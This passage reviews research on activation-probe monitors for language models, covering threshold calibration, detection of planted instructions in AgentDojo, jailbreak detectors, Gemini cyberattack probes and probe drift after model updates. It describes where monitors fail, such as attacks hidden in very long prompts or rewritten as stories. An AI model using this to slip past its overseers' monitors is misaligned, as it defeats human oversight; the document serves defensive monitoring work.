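| Planted instruction | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 100 | 0 / 5.3 | 18.7 / 52.6 |
| Planted instruction | Activations, averaged | 0.922 | 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10.5 |
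| Failed browser task | Activations, last token | 0.874 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

The planted instructions come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads data containing an attacker's instructions. The monitor scores the agent after the agent has read these instructions but before it acts. Gao ran each case up to ten times and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt scored above the threshold, and a detection if any unsafe attempt did.

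The averaged monitor's AUROC of 0.922 is based on comparing single attempts, but its threshold depends on the highest score in each harmless case. At the 5% setting, it caught none of the 38 positive cases. By the same reasoning as in the sample-size formula, a monitor with a true catch rate above about 7.6% would have less than a 5% chance of missing all 38. Gao planned for at least 40 positive cases and labels the test as having insufficient support, but even if the monitor had caught two additional cases, it would have caught only 2 of 40.

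The results depend heavily on what counts as a case. When Gao recalculated the thresholds using only one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 when using ten attempts per case.

At the 10% budget, the last-token monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more flags would have been 0.17%. More calibration cases of the same kind would not have fixed this mismatch. The rate of flagged harmless cases also varied between settings within AgentDojo. At the 5% budget, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those set in the messaging program Slack.

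The browser tasks had only 23 calibration cases, while the two budgets require 59 and 29. The policy therefore never raised an alarm, and Gao does not count the absence of false alarms as a success. A developer could have foreseen this by counting the independent harmless tasks before training a probe.

None of the four targets reached the third level, but activations clearly improved detection for two of them. On high-stakes requests, adding activations to a word-based monitor raised detection at the 5% setting from 37.8% to 64.2%. For refusal, 207 of the 969 test requests had also appeared in the training data. On the other 762, adding activations still raised detection from 62.3% to 70.7%.

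In an exploratory experiment on refusal, Gao trained the monitor to rank well specifically at false-alarm rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, yet detection at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. This result is a reason to compare monitors at the intended threshold. The training method is not yet dependable, though, because a version aimed at 5% made detection worse.

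### Calibration data that don't resemble real traffic

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues found a similar mismatch in detectors of jailbreak prompts (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026). They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. Depending on the monitored model, a linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8% of these prompts, and MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, flagged 11.6% to 27.2%. Calibrating MTK on an equally small set of real users' prompts lowered the false-alarm rate, so the number of calibration prompts doesn't explain the gap.

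Recalibrating on real users' prompts lowered the linear probe's average detection rate for Llama-2 across 12 families of jailbreaks from 95% to 71%. At a 1% budget, no detector that reads the model's internals caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average, for any of the four models.

One family of attacks appends a string of characters designed to break the model's safeguards. On Llama-2, MTK ranked these attacks well, with an AUROC of 0.942, but caught only 11.4% of them at a measured false-alarm rate of 5.4%. At 7.6%, it caught them all, because the attacks it had missed scored just below the first threshold. A developer can find such jumps before deployment by plotting the detection rate for each kind of attack separately around the intended threshold.

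### Training with very few positive examples

Harmless examples are usually plentiful, but a developer may have only a few confirmed cases of a rare behaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and many negative ones. The two tasks were recognising spam emails, with 1,750 negative examples, and recognising dishonest answers in MASK, with 340.

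For the five best probes, using all the negative examples instead of equal numbers of each label raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the AUROC advantage almost disappeared.

Synthetic examples also helped. On the spam task, adding one spam email written by a language model for each real one improved the probes about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Adding enough synthetic emails to make the set 10 or 20 times its original size made performance worse on average, perhaps because the probes learned the language model's style.

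These results come from tests under favourable conditions. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples where the monitored model knew the right answer, and the main test examples came from the same sources as the training data. When they tested the spam probes on text messages, the extra negative examples raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points.

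A few examples may be enough to train a probe but not to show that it works. To establish with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 80% of positive cases, a developer needs to test it on at least 14 independent positive cases not used in training, and the monitor has to catch all of them, since 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044. If it misses one, the developer needs more cases.

### The changes in data that broke Google's probes

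Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes for Gemini on data that differed from the training data in several ways. The training set had 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They chose thresholds on separate validation data, giving false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks. They gave false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions much less weight, because occasional ones were acceptable.

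The table compares three probes trained without long prompts. The averaging probe gives every token equal weight, and the attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The window probe, which the team selected for further experiments, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. The last column shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text. All figures are percentages.

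| Test data | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in long prompts, missed | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks over several turns, missed | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks, missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
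| Ordinary short prompts, false alarms | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless long prompts, false alarms | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Prompt length reduced performance the most. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the team built the long attacks similarly, by surrounding a harmful request with computer code. In a prompt of that length, a 100-token request contributes about 0.01% of a plain average, so a developer could have predicted the averaging probe's failure from its formula alone.

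Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to trigger an alarm, just as an agent's many steps do. One probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.1% of ordinary short ones. The ten-token windows kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. An attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well, missing 1.3% of long attacks with a 1.2% false alarm rate, but training it took 22 times the resources.

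Better designs helped much less against attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The window probe still missed 42.5% of them, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about a fifth. The validation data included neither these attacks nor the long prompts, so the team couldn't have detected either problem from validation scores. Google drew on the results for the probes it later deployed in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

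### Monitors after a model update

A deployed model also changes. Its developer may fine-tune it on new data or quantise it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. The model then computes different activations from the same text, but the probe stays the same.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of model update. The probes covered four targets and six layers, for a total of 2,520 comparisons. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a big drop and a final AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

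Quantisation caused big drops in 0.8 to 3.3% of comparisons, depending on the method, and no failures. The fine-tuning methods, which train small matrices added to the model's weights, caused big drops in 43 to 54% and failures in 13.75%. Across all updates, probes for personal information had big drops in 57% of comparisons, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for refusal. Probes retrained on the new activations typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information without erasing it.

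Duan then tried to predict each change in AUROC before testing the updated model, using three groups of features. The simplest were the model, target, layer and kind of update. The second group measured the probe's original performance, including its detection rate at low false-alarm rates. The third described the original activations and probe, such as the distance between the average activations for the two labels and the size of the probe's weights.

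The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual changes in AUROC, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The lookup method uses the average change in similar past cases as its prediction.

| What was missing from the predictor's training data | Best lookup method | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The particular update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| The whole family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
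| The monitor's target | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| The monitored model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

The simplest features provided most of the predictive power, with a correlation of 0.669 on their own. Adding the probe's original performance and related measures raised it to 0.681, and adding the description of the activations raised it to 0.703. Duan reports the best of several learning methods, which probably overstates the predictor's performance somewhat. Two models are also too few to show that the predictor would work on a third. It must be trained on data from earlier updates, but a developer without that data can still use the main pattern and recheck monitors after any fine-tuning, starting with those for personal information.

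Smaller numerical changes seem to matter even less than quantisation. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) varied how many prompts a model processed at once and whether it calculated with 16 or 32 bits. Only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts on prompts changed. Verdicts on text the model generated changed more often, mainly because rounding differences changed the words it wrote.

Duan's criteria use AUROC, so a monitor can pass them and still have a badly placed threshold. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is set for a 1% false-alarm rate. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation of the harmless scores, AUROC stays the same, but the false-alarm rate rises to about 9%.

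Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found such shifts in real models. They set thresholds for 1% false alarms on probes that detect harmful prompts, then replaced each model with a later public version. In the first group of tests, mostly updates from a base model to one trained to follow instructions, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the second group, all but one of the updates started from a model already trained to follow instructions. The rate at least doubled in two of nine cases, one of which was the update from a base model. In another case, the rate fell by more than half, and the share of harmful prompts caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in either group.

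A developer can detect most of these shifts without new labels by keeping the harmless calibration prompts. After an update, the developer scores them again and compares

[1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

where T is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the old scores, μ₁ and σ₁ are those of the new ones, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The ratio estimates how much the false-alarm rate has changed. Across the layers in the first group, Shire and Kim's check flagged 92% of the cases where the real rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the rest. A rule based on two of Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 2% of the damaged cases.

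Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. But the monitor may then catch fewer harmful prompts than before, so the developer also needs labelled examples of them to measure detection at the new threshold.
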